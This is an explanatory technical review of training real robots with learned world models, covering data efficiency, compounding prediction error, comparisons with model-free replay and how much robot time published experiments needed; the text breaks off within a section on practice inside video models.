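# Training real robots with learned world models: data efficiency, compounding prediction error and safety on hardware

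## What it means to train a robot through a learned model

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a formula scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour to raise later scores. On a physical robot, every trial takes time and puts stress on the parts, so researchers have looked for ways to move some of the practice off the hardware. One way is to train a neural network on the robot's own experience to predict what the robot's actions will do, and then use those predictions for practice or planning. Such a network is called a world model, and learning that relies on one is called model-based reinforcement learning. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik's 1943 proposal that organisms carry working models of the world and try out actions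 in them first.

### The basic terms, on a walking robot

ANYmal D is a four-legged robot with three motorised joints in each leg. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Robotic World Model*, trained a controller that makes the robot walk at whatever velocity an operator commands. The controller sends the robot an action fifty times a second, consisting of twelve numbers that give a target position for each joint.

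The state is everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what happens next, including things no sensor on board measures, such as how slippery the floor is. The observation is what the sensors provide. For the world model of ANYmal D, it consists of 45 numbers: three for the body's velocity, three for its rate of turning, three for the direction of gravity relative to the body, and a position, a velocity and a torque for each of the twelve joints. Because a single observation omits so much, the model takes in the last 32 observations and actions, a little over half a second of history. If a foot has been sliding for several steps, for example, that history contains some information about the floor.

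The policy is the rule that turns what the robot senses into an action. Here it is a neural network that also takes the commanded velocity and the previous action as input.

Reward is the score for a single time step. The main term in Li and colleagues' formula is 1 when the body moves at exactly the commanded horizontal velocity, and about 0.37 when it is off by a quarter of a metre per second. Other terms subtract points when the body bounces or tilts, when the wrong part of a leg touches something, and when the motors strain or the commands change abruptly. Another term adds points for the time the feet spend in the air. The formula doesn't otherwise specify a gait, so the robot has to learn one during training.

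A policy that maximised only the next reward could lunge forward and fall a moment later. Training therefore maximises the return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ sets how fast the weights shrink. For ANYmal D it is 0.99, so a reward one second (50 steps) later has a weight of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, and a reward ten seconds later has a weight below 0.01. The first two seconds carry nearly two thirds of the total weight, which is long enough for a fall to lower the value assigned to the stumble that caused it.

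### From the robot to the model and back

Each time step on the robot produces a transition, which consists of an observation, the action that followed, and the next observation. A memory called the replay buffer stores these transitions, and the world model trains on them to predict the next observation from the earlier ones and the action. Once the model predicts reasonably well, it can run on its own output. The policy picks an action, the model predicts the result, the policy picks another action based on that prediction, and the cycle repeats. Such a run is called a rollout, and its number of steps is the horizon. Researchers often call the process imagination. The training algorithm scores the imagined steps and adjusts the policy, which then runs on the robot to collect more data.

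The amounts of imagined experience are large. In each round of policy training Li and colleagues started 4,096 imagined robots from stored observations and ran each for 100 steps. That makes 409,600 transitions, or more than two hours of walking, without a motor turning. (In their study a physics simulator took the place of the real robot during training, and only the finished policy went onto the hardware.)

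In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) ran the whole loop on real robots, without a simulator. Their four-legged robot, a Unitree A1, started on its back and was walking after about an hour. One process controlled the robot and added data to the buffer while another continuously trained the model and the policy, so the robot did not have to stop while the networks learned.

Running the new policy on the real robot matters as much as training it in the model. A better policy takes the robot into situations that the earlier data do not cover, where the model's predictions are unreliable. Prediction errors can also grow along a rollout, and a policy can come to depend on those errors. Data collected with the new policy show where the predictions fail.

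Model-free learning improves the policy directly from real transitions, so it avoids the errors of a learned model. It can work on hardware. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) taught a 1.2-kilogram four-legged robot to walk in about an hour with each of two model-free algorithms, one of which simply chose among eight predefined leg movements every half second. The usual objection to model-free learning is poor sample efficiency, meaning that it needs a lot of real interaction to reach a given level of performance. On the A1, Wu and colleagues gave the model-free algorithm Soft Actor-Critic the same hour, and it learned to roll over but not to stand or walk, though a single training run is weak evidence for a general ranking. The distinction between model-free and model-based methods is also less sharp than the names suggest. Li and colleagues improved their policy with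 Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard model-free algorithm, but their method was model-based because the algorithm's experience came from a learned model.

### What the model predicts

*World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires a world model's predictions to change with the robot's action in a way that helps to choose between actions, but leaves open what quantity the model should predict. A network that generates convincing video of a robot arm without taking the commands into account is of little use for control.

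The model of ANYmal D predicts the state of the robot's body as the sensors report it. Its output is short, and every number has a physical meaning, so an engineer can compare a predicted joint angle with a measured one. It also predicts which knees and feet are touching the ground and whether the robot has fallen. But a body-state model covers only what someone decided to measure, so those 45 numbers could not represent an object such as a cup on a table.

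Many robots that work from cameras use a latent model. An encoder network compresses the images and joint readings into a short code, the latent state. A second network predicts the next code from the current one and the action, and a third predicts the reward. Because the model does not have to generate images along the way, imagined practice takes little computation. Wu and colleagues trained on batches of about 16,000 imagined states on a single graphics processor. However, the code is hard to inspect, and compression can discard details that matter to the task. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* gives the examples of a thin obstacle or the contact between a gripper and an object, which take up few pixels but can decide whether a task succeeds. A decoder network can turn the codes back into pictures for a human to check. When Wu and colleagues did this for one of their robot arms,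 an orange ball turned green in an imagined sequence.

Latent models can also learn from data collected outside the laboratory. *World Models* (2026) describes V-JEPA 2, which first learned to represent video from more than a million hours of internet footage. Its developers then used fewer than 62 hours of robot recordings to train a predictor of the effects of actions.

A video model predicts camera frames. It keeps spatial detail that a latent code may lose, and it too can start from internet video, which shows far more objects and motions than any laboratory could record. But generating frames takes a lot of computation, and a sequence can look right even when objects vanish or contacts never happen. Of the three types of model, this one seems the hardest to check by eye because its output looks so realistic.

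### What the robot does with the predictions

When a policy is trained entirely in imagined rollouts, as on ANYmal D and the A1, the heavy computation happens before the robot has to act, and the world model does not need to run on the robot. The finished policy is a small network that Li and colleagues measured at one millisecond per step, well within the 20 milliseconds that a 50 Hz controller allows.

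A learned model can also add imagined transitions to the real ones a robot learns from. This approach dates back to Richard Sutton's Dyna-Q of 1990, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains step by step. After each real action, the algorithm updates its estimate of how good that action was, records the outcome in the model, and then makes further updates from outcomes the model supplies for situations and actions it has already encountered. *WorldSample* (Xue, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with a robot arm and a video model. It creates several imagined variants of each real attempt by slightly altering the arm's actions, generating the video that would have followed, and using a separate network to label the result as a success or a failure. Across five tasks, average success rose from 56% with real data alone to 82%, and average training time fell from 83 minutes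 to 64. The learning algorithm gives the imagined data less weight while the policy is still unsettled.

The model can also run while the robot moves. In model predictive control, a planner uses the model to compare many short action sequences, executes the first part of the best one, and plans again from the newly measured state. This needs no trained policy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the model can learn from data that contain no rewards, and an engineer can then use it for any goal. A robot that has learned how its legs respond could in principle switch from walking to climbing if an engineer changed the scoring formula, provided the data cover the movements that climbing requires. But the planner has to finish its search before the next command is due, which at 50 Hz means within 20 milliseconds. Planning with a video model is especially slow, since the model has to generate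 images for each candidate sequence.

### Why an hour on the robot is expensive

A robot that receives 50 commands a second produces 50 × 3,600 = 180,000 transitions in an hour. Lower control rates produce fewer. The A1 in *DayDreamer* ran at 20 Hz and produced 72,000 an hour, while an arm that makes two decisions a second produces 7,200. The count at 50 commands a second somewhat overstates how much information the data contains, because observations a fiftieth of a second apart are nearly the same.

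180,000 transitions is a small number compared with what learning algorithms use in simulation. Li and colleagues report that a conventional model-free controller for ANYmal D used 250 million simulated transitions. At 50 Hz, that is about 1,389 hours, or 58 days of continuous walking. The simulator generated this data in ten minutes because it can run faster than real time and simulate many robots at once. A laboratory can buy more robots to collect data faster, but each one still runs in real time.

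Failed attempts can take up a large share of a robot's training time. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) tracked how a small arm used its time as it moved a cube into a tray and back out, so that each task set up the other. Over 51 minutes of robot time, failed attempts took up 27% of execution time under one scheduling rule and 36% under another, a difference too small to be significant over so few sessions. A failed attempt could run to the full 48-second limit. A world model can learn from a failed grasp, perhaps as much as from a successful one, but the attempt still uses robot time. When the arm knocked the cube out of reach, a person had to put it back.

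Nearly every account of robots said to learn by themselves also involves people. Wu and colleagues moved the A1 whenever it reached the end of its training area. Lupu and colleagues had to stop their robot and untangle it from its own cables. Someone also has to watch for danger, and Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this limits how long training can go on, because supervisors tire and their time costs money. Automatic resets reduce the work but don't eliminate it, and the survey *Physical AI* (2026) still lists human oversight and physical safeguards among the requirements for safe exploration.

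Training also wears out the robot. Early in training, the policy sends nearly random commands, which are hard on gears and joints. *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes tightening screws and sometimes replacing motors as a routine part of training legged robots. The builders of the Open Ant list worn foot tips, cracked leg housings, a broken hip cover and worn plastic gears. One leg snapped during an experiment, but they were able to repair it within ten minutes because the robot is light and its parts are 3D-printed.

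Crashes matter much more on a machine like ANYmal D. When Li and colleagues trained a policy and its model together in simulation, the policy repeatedly exploited small errors in the model, and the simulated robot crashed more than 20 times on average before training ended. They judged that so many crashes would damage a real robot, and that it would also need a way to get back up after each one. They kept that stage of training off the hardware.

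## How a learned model gets more out of each minute on the robot

The model computes each imagined transition from a starting point in the stored data, an action from the policy, and its weights, which come from earlier recordings and the designers' built-in assumptions. Imagined transitions therefore add no new measurements of the world. If the robot was never recorded on ice, ten million imagined steps won't reveal how it behaves there. Any saving in robot time has to come from making fuller use of the recordings and the model's assumptions.

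The amount of imagined practice can still be enormous. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, extended their model of ANYmal D so that it also estimates how unreliable each prediction is. They call the result RWM-U, and they train policies in it from a fixed set of recordings. Each round of policy training again runs 4,096 imagined robots for 100 steps, and there are up to 2,500 rounds:

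4,096 × 100 × 2,500 = 1,024,000,000 imagined transitions

At 50 steps a second, the roughly one billion imagined transitions equal about 237 days of walking. The listed settings for training the model give six million recorded transitions, or about 33 hours, which makes about 170 imagined transitions for every recorded one. Li and colleagues also recorded roughly an hour on the real robot, or 180,000 transitions. Dividing by that number instead would give a ratio of about 5,700, but this is an illustration and not a reported result, because nothing in the paper links these settings to that hour of data. Li and colleagues do report a policy trained only on real recordings, but they add that real data alone did not make learning fully stable and suggest mixing in simulated data. On the project's website, ETH Zurich likewise describes the real recordings as a "modest amount" added to other data.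 Neither ratio measures how much robot time the model saves, since doubling the length of the imagined training would double the ratio without reducing the time spent on the robot.

### Where the saving comes from

In many manipulation tasks the reward stays at zero until the task is complete. If an arm fumbles with a cube for forty seconds and never gets it into the tray, a model-free algorithm learns little except that the attempt failed. A model can learn long before the robot first succeeds, because every step of a failed attempt shows what an action did. On ANYmal D each transition supplies 45 measured values to check a prediction against, or 8.1 million values in an hour. Many of them are nearly redundant, so the hour isn't 45 times as informative.

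A recording also shows the outcome of only one action at each moment, but a model can estimate what the others would have done. Young, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, isolated this effect in a maze of nine cells. Their data contained every possible move in mazes with one wall, plus a selection of moves in test mazes with two. When the selection covered only the moves along the correct path, an agent that learned directly from the recordings failed. In one cell the correct move was to the right, but moving up from there had been better in all the one-wall mazes, and the agent had no record of the new wall that blocked the way up. An agent with a learned model succeeded. Its network had learned from the one-wall mazes that walls block movement, a rule nobody had built in, so it could predict the outcomes of the missing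 moves.

The researchers then limited the test-maze data to moves from a single cell. One-step imagined rollouts now failed as well, while ten-step rollouts succeeded because they could reach cells that the recordings did not cover. With no data from the test mazes, every agent failed. A robot's contacts with the ground are much harder to generalise from than the maze's very simple rule.

An engineer can also use the same model for several tasks, because its predictions of motion remain valid when the reward formula changes, even though the old estimates of how good each action is become obsolete. On ANYmal D, a transition recorded during a left turn improves the same model that is later used to train the policy to walk straight. The benefit grows with the number of tasks that share the data and is small for a robot with a single fixed task.

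Finally, engineers can reduce the amount of new data a model needs by building known physics into it or training it first on older recordings. *Finetuning Offline World Models in the Real World* (2023) describes a model that starts from existing data from a real robot and continues to learn as the robot practises. This reduces the new robot time, but a fair total should include the time spent collecting the older recordings.

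### When the dynamics are easier to learn than the values

Most model-free methods on robots learn a value function, which estimates the return from a state. A Q-function is a value function that also takes an action as input, and researchers often call the network that learns it the critic. The critic is trained using the Bellman equation, which sets the value of an action equal to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. A critic also generalises from its data, so it isn't obvious that generalising through a model works better.

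Young and colleagues partly explain how a learned model gets more out of the same data, with a theorem about deterministic problems with a known reward formula. The theorem compares two approaches that both start with all the worlds the designer's assumptions allow. The first discards every world that contradicts the recorded transitions and works out the optimal action values in those that remain. The second keeps every value function that satisfies the Bellman equation on the same transitions. The first never leaves more candidate value functions than the second, and sometimes it leaves fewer.

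Suppose a floor is either slippery everywhere or slippery nowhere, and a robot slips in the middle of an open room, where slipping doesn't affect its score. The values at that spot are the same for both floors, so the Bellman equation can't be used to distinguish them. A model fitted to the slip rules out the floor with good grip, which changes the value of walking along the edge of a staircase. The model loses this advantage if its designer assumes no link between one place and another, because a slip in the room then gives no information about the staircase.

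The dynamics can also be simpler to learn than the value function. Take a state x between 0 and 1 that becomes 2x at each step if it is below one half, and 2(1 − x) otherwise. Two straight lines describe these dynamics completely. But if the only reward is the value of x after ten steps, the return as a function of the starting state is a zigzag of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 straight pieces, and a critic has to learn all of them. *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves that for certain constructed problems with simple dynamics, no neural network of fixed depth and reasonable width can approximate the best Q-function or the best policy. The paper also notes that the dynamics can be more complex than the Q-function, and it reports finding no practical environment whose Q-function a large enough network couldn't approximate. Even a simple model isn't necessarily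 safe to run for many steps, because small errors can grow quickly. In the example above, an error in x doubles at almost every step.

For one standard problem in control theory, the linear quadratic regulator, the size of the gap is known. The state x is a list of n numbers, the control input u is a list of d numbers, and the state evolves as

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ

where w is random noise and the algorithm does not know the matrices A and B. The cost grows with the squares of the state and the input. Tu and Recht (2018), in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, first compared two ways of estimating the value function of a fixed controller. The model-based method fits the dynamics by least squares and calculates the value function from them. The model-free method, least-squares temporal difference learning, fits the value function directly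 to the observed costs. In the family of systems they analysed, the expected squared error after T steps is at most of order n²/T with the model and at least of order n³/T without it, so the model-free method needs about n times as much data.

Counting unknowns roughly explains why. Each transition supplies n equations for the n² unknown entries in the dynamics under a fixed controller, but only one equation for the value function's unknowns, which number about n²/2.

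Tu and Recht then compared methods for finding a good controller in a simplified case where control effort is not penalized and the best controller cancels the state as far as the noise allows. The model-free method was policy gradient, which adjusts the controller after each trial in a direction estimated from that trial. Its results are noisy, so practitioners subtract a reference value, called a baseline, from the measured costs to reduce the noise. The bounds below give the excess cost after N trials of T steps each, leaving out constants.

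| Method | Excess cost |
|---|---|
| Model fitted by least squares | at most nd/N |
| Policy gradient, best baseline (advantage function) | at least nd²/N |
| Policy gradient, value function as baseline | at least Tn²d/N |
| Policy gradient, simple baseline | at least T²n³d/N |

With twelve control inputs, as on ANYmal D, policy gradient would need roughly twelve times as many trials as the model-based method, even with the best baseline. This comparison favors policy gradient in one respect, because the two better baselines use exact values that a real algorithm would have to estimate. Tu and Recht also proved that no algorithm can improve on the order nd/N for this family of problems.

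The fitted model here approaches the true dynamics as data accumulate, but robots are not linear, and a neural network model never matches their dynamics exactly. The policy gradient method is also a weak baseline because it discards each trial after one update, while many current model-free methods keep their data and reuse it.

### What stored experience can do without a model

van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, argue that a replay buffer is already a kind of model. Asked about a state and action that the robot has recorded, it returns exactly what happened. A learned model that starts from the same states and repeats the same actions can at best reproduce those answers, and it takes more computation to do so.

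"When to Use Parametric Models in Reinforcement Learning?" compares SimPLe and Rainbow DQN on 26 Atari video games. SimPLe trained its policy entirely on transitions from a learned model. It used about 100,000 real interactions per game, equivalent to two hours of play, and 15.2 million transitions from the model. Rainbow is a model-free algorithm that replays stored real transitions. The paper's version updates after every interaction instead of every fourth, starts replaying sooner, and adds up rewards over 20 steps instead of 3 before relying on its own value estimate. With 3.2 million replayed transitions, it matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 interactions and exceeded it by about 25% after 100,000. It scored higher than SimPLe in 17 of the 26 games. SimPLe had appeared better than earlier versions of Rainbow largely because those versions used settings meant for far more data.

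The paper also shows that imagined transitions can make learning diverge in cases where replay is stable. In its example, state 2 always has twice the estimated value of state 1, and every reward is zero, so the correct estimate is zero. If the algorithm updates state 1 using a predicted move to state 2, a positive estimate rises, because the update moves state 1's value toward state 2's higher one. Updates at state 2 would bring the estimate back down. Full recorded episodes contain the two kinds of update in the right proportion, but a model can keep predicting moves into states from which the algorithm seldom starts an update. The estimate can then grow without limit, even if the predictions are correct.

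The argument applies to models that only imitate the buffer. The maze agent of Young and colleagues benefited from its model because the model could predict the results of moves that were not in the buffer. Van Hasselt and colleagues themselves expected models to help an agent choose an action by looking ahead from its current state.

Replay also allows a model-free algorithm to learn more from each real step by updating more often. *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines the update-to-data ratio as the number of updates per real interaction and explains why raising it can hurt learning. The critic learns from its own estimate of the best next action, so it overvalues actions that look best partly by mistake, and frequent updates spread the mistake.

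*Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) countered this by training several critics and using the lowest estimate from a small random subset, typically two out of ten. On standard simulated control tasks, the algorithm did at least as well as a leading model-based one, with fewer parameters and a shorter running time. Model-based methods had often made many updates per step while the model-free methods they were compared with made one, so some of the data efficiency credited to models probably came from the extra updates.

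### When imagined data stops a policy from improving

Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), one of the best-known descendants of Dyna, adds short imagined rollouts to the data of Soft Actor-Critic, the model-free algorithm that Wu and colleagues ran on the A1. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) tested MBPO on two collections of simulated tasks that use the same physics engine. MBPO did at least as well as Soft Actor-Critic on six tasks from OpenAI Gym, but generally did worse on fifteen from the DeepMind Control Suite. On six of those fifteen, it never improved on a random policy. Aligned Latent Models, another Dyna-style algorithm, showed the same pattern.

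In these experiments 95% of each training batch was imagined, and every rollout lasted only one step, so accumulated error could not be the cause. Reducing the imagined share improved the results, but trying 174 combinations of settings in 441 runs did not. The researchers then replaced the learned model with the simulator, which made the predictions perfect. The policies improved, but in four of the six tasks tested, MBPO still did not consistently beat Soft Actor-Critic. The researchers called the gap fundamental, but noted that DreamerV3, a successor to the algorithm in *DayDreamer*, performs very well on the same suite.

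A year later, in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) traced much of the failure to two details of how MBPO trains its model. The first is that one network predicts both the next state and the reward, and training reduces the combined error. In the failing tasks the two quantities had very different scales, so the network learned to predict the reward poorly and predicted rewards near zero. The critic, trained mostly on imagined data, then estimated that every action had little value. Standardizing each quantity separately corrected this. The second is that the network predicts the change in the state, which is common practice. In the task they examined most closely, this made its predictions much more uncertain than predicting the next state directly.

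Neither correction was enough alone. With both, MBPO beat Soft Actor-Critic in five of the seven tasks that the later paper counts as complete failures, and it kept its performance on Gym. This weakens the earlier conclusion that the gap was fundamental. It is harder to reconcile with the test of the perfect model, although the two sets of tasks were not identical. A more accurate model may not always produce a better agent. Young and colleagues found a case where an agent did better with a learned model than with a perfect one, because the learned model smoothed out abrupt changes in reward and motion.

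The two tasks that still failed involve a one-legged hopper. Removing the contact-force reading, which changes abruptly when the foot lands, let the corrected algorithm match Soft Actor-Critic at standing but not at hopping. Legged robots encounter such abrupt changes constantly. Two variants of MBPO that filter out or penalise uncertain predictions also failed on a humanoid standing task until the same corrections were applied, so even with an uncertainty estimate, it is still necessary to check that the model has learned the reward.

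Dong, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Q-Learning with World Models*, avoid the problem by training the policy and critic only on real transitions. Before each action, the policy proposes several candidates, the model predicts where each would lead over a short horizon, and the critic scores the predicted states and further actions. The robot executes a candidate with a high combined score. Van Hasselt and colleagues had recommended a similar use of models. A false prediction can still cause a poor choice of action, but it never enters the training data.

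On two simulated manipulation benchmarks, Robomimic and LIBERO, the method learned from less interaction than strong earlier methods and reached better final performance. However, its model had already trained on demonstrations, and the version that works from images started from a large video model, so the result doesn't show how much interaction a model trained from scratch could save.

### When to expect a saving

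A learned model is most useful when real steps are much harder to get than computation. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* reports that Dyna learned a maze in 62,000 real steps, compared with 531,000 for ordinary Q-learning, but used about six times as much computation. On a physical robot, saving that many steps is usually worth the extra computation.

The dynamics should also have regularities that carry over from one situation to another, and the recordings have to be varied enough for the model to learn them. ANYmal's legs, for example, obey the same mechanics whichever way it walks. But the group's hour of real data came from a competent controller that never fell, so it contains almost nothing about falling. A policy that strays far from that controller's behaviour will need more real data, however long it practises in the model.

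The case for using a model is stronger when rewards are rare, provided that the robot sometimes encounters a reward or the designer can calculate it from the predicted state. Calculating it requires measurements of the quantities in the reward formula. The real recordings of ANYmal D lacked contact labels, which the formula uses, and Li and colleagues attribute part of the instability to the resulting reward errors.

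A learned model will probably reduce robot time only slightly on a single task with frequent, informative rewards, where a model-free method can learn a lot from replay. Any claimed reduction needs a comparison with that method on the same robot, using a high update-to-data ratio and any earlier recordings the model learned from.

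## How much robot time learned models have saved

Reports of robots that learn to walk usually lead with a training time, such as an hour, twenty minutes or three minutes, which leaves out much of what the robots needed. A full count includes the minutes the robot spent moving, the number of control steps in that time, the demonstrations people recorded beforehand, the corrections they made during training, and whatever returned the robot to its starting point after an attempt. It also includes recordings from other robots, if a network learned from them in advance, and any simulator, even one the engineers used only to choose settings.

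The same number of steps can take very different amounts of time on different robots. One arm in *DayDreamer* made a decision about every two seconds and needed about ten hours, or 18,000 steps, to learn to move a soft object between two bins. A four-legged robot that receives 100 commands a second completes 18,000 steps in three minutes. Minutes are a better measure than steps of the effort an experiment takes, because someone has to supervise the robot the whole time.

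The table below applies this count to seven experiments and one baseline. Three experiments taught four-legged robots to walk. Wu and colleagues used a world model, *Learning to Walk from Three Minutes of Real-World Data* (Levy, Westenbroek and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) used a model with known physics built in, and *A Walk in the Park* (Smith, Kostrikov and Levine, 2022) used no model. The other four trained robot arms with the help of video models: *WorldSample* (Xue and colleagues), *WMPO* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), *RISE* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) and *World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The baseline is HIL-SERL, a model-free method that Xue and colleagues ran for comparison.

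| Experiment | Robot data for the task | What else went in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 1 hour (72,000 steps) | People moved the robot at the edge of its training area | Rolls over, stands up and walks |
| Smith and colleagues | 17 minutes (under 20,000 steps) | People lifted and turned the robot; a ready-made policy for getting up; settings chosen in simulation | Walks, in all four runs on flat ground |
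| Levy and colleagues | 3 minutes (18,000 steps) | A built-in stepping pattern; known masses; motion capture | 0.98 m/s on hard ground |
| Xue and colleagues, WorldSample | 20 demonstrations, then 64 minutes per task on average | Human corrections; a pretrained video model | 82% average success |
| Xue and colleagues, HIL-SERL | 20 demonstrations, then 83 minutes per task on average | Human corrections | 56% average success |
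| Zhu and colleagues | 200 demonstrations and 128 attempts | A policy and a video model pretrained on other robots' recordings | 70% success, up from 53% |
| Yang and colleagues | 2,286 to 3,063 demonstrations and 507 to 610 attempts per task | The same kinds of pretraining; 540 human corrections for one task | 85% to 95% success, up from 30% to 35% |
| Sharma and colleagues | None new | A policy and a video model pretrained on public recordings | 58% to 78% success on four tasks |

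### Three robots that learned to walk

The A1 robot in *DayDreamer* rolled off its back within five minutes and learned to stand about 20 minutes later. After about an hour it was walking with a pronking gait, in which all four feet leave the ground together. Wu and colleagues then knocked it over repeatedly with a pole, and within ten more minutes it had learned to withstand light pushes and get up quickly after hard ones. In the single run with Soft Actor-Critic, the robot never stood up, and people had to free its legs when they locked together.

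Later in 2022, Smith and colleagues taught the same type of robot to walk in 20 minutes with a model-free algorithm. The algorithm, a version of Soft Actor-Critic, updated its critic 20 times after each time step on the robot. Four runs on foam mats all succeeded with less than 17 minutes of data, and the rest of the 20 minutes went on resets, turning the robot around and preparing the software. The robot also learned to walk on a mattress, a thick layer of bark, a lawn and a hiking trail, in about 20 minutes each.

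The A1 in *A Walk in the Park* learned without a world model, three times as fast as the A1 in *DayDreamer*, which used one, but it had an easier task. Whenever it fell, a policy from earlier work put it back on its feet, whereas the A1 in *DayDreamer* had to learn to get up. *A Walk in the Park* also restricted each joint to a small range around a standing pose, and in simulation its algorithm made no progress without that restriction. A robot lying on its back would probably need a wider range to get up.

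The lack of a model may not be the only reason Soft Actor-Critic failed in *DayDreamer*. To protect the motors, Wu and colleagues filtered out rapid changes in the commands. Smith and colleagues found in simulation that such a filter slows learning, because the robot's response then depends on earlier commands as well as the current one. A world model with a memory can keep track of those commands, so the filter may have hurt Soft Actor-Critic more.

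The 20 minutes do not include the time spent preparing the method. Smith and colleagues chose the joint damping, the range of movement and the learning algorithm in simulation, with ten runs for each option. Early trials on the real robot exposed a flaw in the reward, which measured speed in the direction the robot's body pointed and so rewarded diving head first into the ground. They corrected the reward and changed the default pose, which had led to too many failures on hardware. Their table of training data correctly shows no simulated samples for the final runs, but a laboratory starting with a new robot would have to repeat some of this work.

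Levy and colleagues reduced the robot time to three minutes on a Unitree Go1, a similar robot from the same manufacturer. Training consisted of 18 ten-second rounds on the robot, with the model and the policy learning between rounds. The robot reached 0.98 metres per second on hard ground and 0.53 on memory foam. Three minutes is less than a fifth of the robot time in *A Walk in the Park*, but the number of control steps is only about a tenth lower, because the Go1 received commands five times as often.

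The Go1 also started with more help. A gait generator made it step in place, lifting its feet in diagonal pairs, and the policy adjusted where the feet landed and how high the body stood. The engineers supplied the robot's masses and geometry, so the model mainly had to learn the forces from the ground and the friction in the joints. In simulation, errors in the supplied values of up to 25% for the masses and 50% for the damping made little difference. A motion-capture system measured the robot's speed, while Smith and colleagues relied on an onboard estimate that was consistently too low. The hardware results come from one experiment on each surface.

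The rewards also differed. *DayDreamer* gave no extra reward for speeds above 0.3 metres per second, while Levy and colleagues rewarded speed without a limit. The final speeds are therefore weak evidence of which learning method works better.

A simulated experiment by Levy and colleagues separates some of these influences. With the same gait generator, Soft Actor-Critic eventually learned to walk but needed 250 times as much interaction as their method. Some of that gap comes from the physics in their model, since a model without it also learned more slowly and reached a lower reward. Some may come from the baseline, which was standard Soft Actor-Critic without the changes that make frequent updates stable, while their own method allows up to 40 policy updates per real step.

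Results from the other robots in *DayDreamer* are consistent with the expectation that a world model helps most when rewards are rare. One arm had to find three balls by camera and move them from one bin to another, and it received a reward only for grasping or releasing a ball. After eight hours of training with a world model, it moved 2.5 balls a minute, close to the rate of people using a joystick. Two model-free algorithms learned only to pick up a ball and drop it in the same bin. On a small wheeled robot that received a reward at every step for being near its goal, a model-free algorithm did as well as the world model after two hours. The two experiments also used different robots and baseline algorithms, so the rewards may not fully explain the difference in results.

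### Two methods on the same arm

Xue and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison between WorldSample and a baseline, HIL-SERL. HIL-SERL learns from demonstrations, from the arm's own attempts, and from a person who takes over when an attempt goes wrong. WorldSample adds imagined attempts to this method. Both used the same arm, cameras, reward, rules for human correction, and 20 demonstrations per task.

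WorldSample begins with a segment of a real attempt. It multiplies each component of the arm's movement by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2, fixed for the whole segment, and adds a little noise at every step. The altered movements stay close to ones the arm has made, so a video model is more likely to predict their results correctly.

Two rules limit the damage from false images. WorldSample balances imagined successes against imagined failures, so that together they don't push the critic's estimates too high or too low. It also adjusts the imagined share of each training batch according to the policy's entropy H, a measure of how random its choices still are:

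ρ(H) = ρₘₐₓ / (1 + κHᵖ)

The constants κ and p set how sharply the share falls as entropy rises. Xue and colleagues set ρₘₐₓ to 0.30, so at most 30% of a batch is imagined. They implemented a linear approximation of the formula.

The video model became useful only after it was trained on real attempts by the arm. Xue and colleagues compared generated images with real ones using the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of image similarity. The downloaded model scored 8.5 decibels, training on the demonstrations raised this to 10.3, and adding the arm's own attempts raised it to 29.7. Demonstrations show few mistakes, so a model trained only on them has little basis for predicting what happens when the arm makes one.

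WorldSample reached 95% success at pressing a toaster's button, inserting a block into a hole and picking out an object among others. Moving a ring from one peg to another remained difficult, although success rose from 10% to 42%.

WorldSample needed 59% fewer training steps than HIL-SERL, 23,000 instead of 56,000, but only 23% less training time. It completed about 360 steps a minute, compared with about 675 for HIL-SERL, and its rate was lower on every task. Xue and colleagues give no direct explanation for the difference, and they use "steps" inconsistently. In the main text they treat fewer steps as less computation and fewer minutes as less physical interaction, but in the appendix they refer to physical training steps.

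The main text's interpretation fits the numbers better. It reports 50% and 33% fewer real interaction steps for the insertion and sorting tasks, exactly matching the reductions in minutes, whereas the steps listed for those tasks fell by 75% and 62%. If the listed steps are network updates, they could fall by more than the minutes because the arm takes just as long to complete an attempt however few updates the policy needs, and generating video may slow the updates by competing for the same processors. For a laboratory counting robot time, the saving is 23%.

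That figure probably understates the benefit, because WorldSample also finished with a much higher success rate and would presumably have reached the baseline's 56% sooner. The amount of human help changed less. On the insertion task, a person corrected the arm for 24% of the execution with WorldSample and 27% with HIL-SERL.

Imagined data can also increase robot time. When Xue and colleagues removed both rules, the insertion task took 69 minutes, compared with 60 for HIL-SERL, although success was still higher at 86% against 63%. Removing only the entropy rule gave 61% success, worse than removing both. This is hard to explain unless results vary considerably between training runs.

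### Practice entirely inside a video model

*WMPO*, *RISE* and *World-Gymnast* start from a vision-language-action policy, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The policy has already been trained on many recordings of robots. All three train it further for particular tasks inside a video model, so robot time goes mainly into the recordings that the policy and the model learn from.

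In *WMPO*, the video model generates a group of complete attempts from the same starting image. A reward network labels each one, and the algorithm makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely. On a real robot, nobody could restore exactly the same starting state for every attempt.

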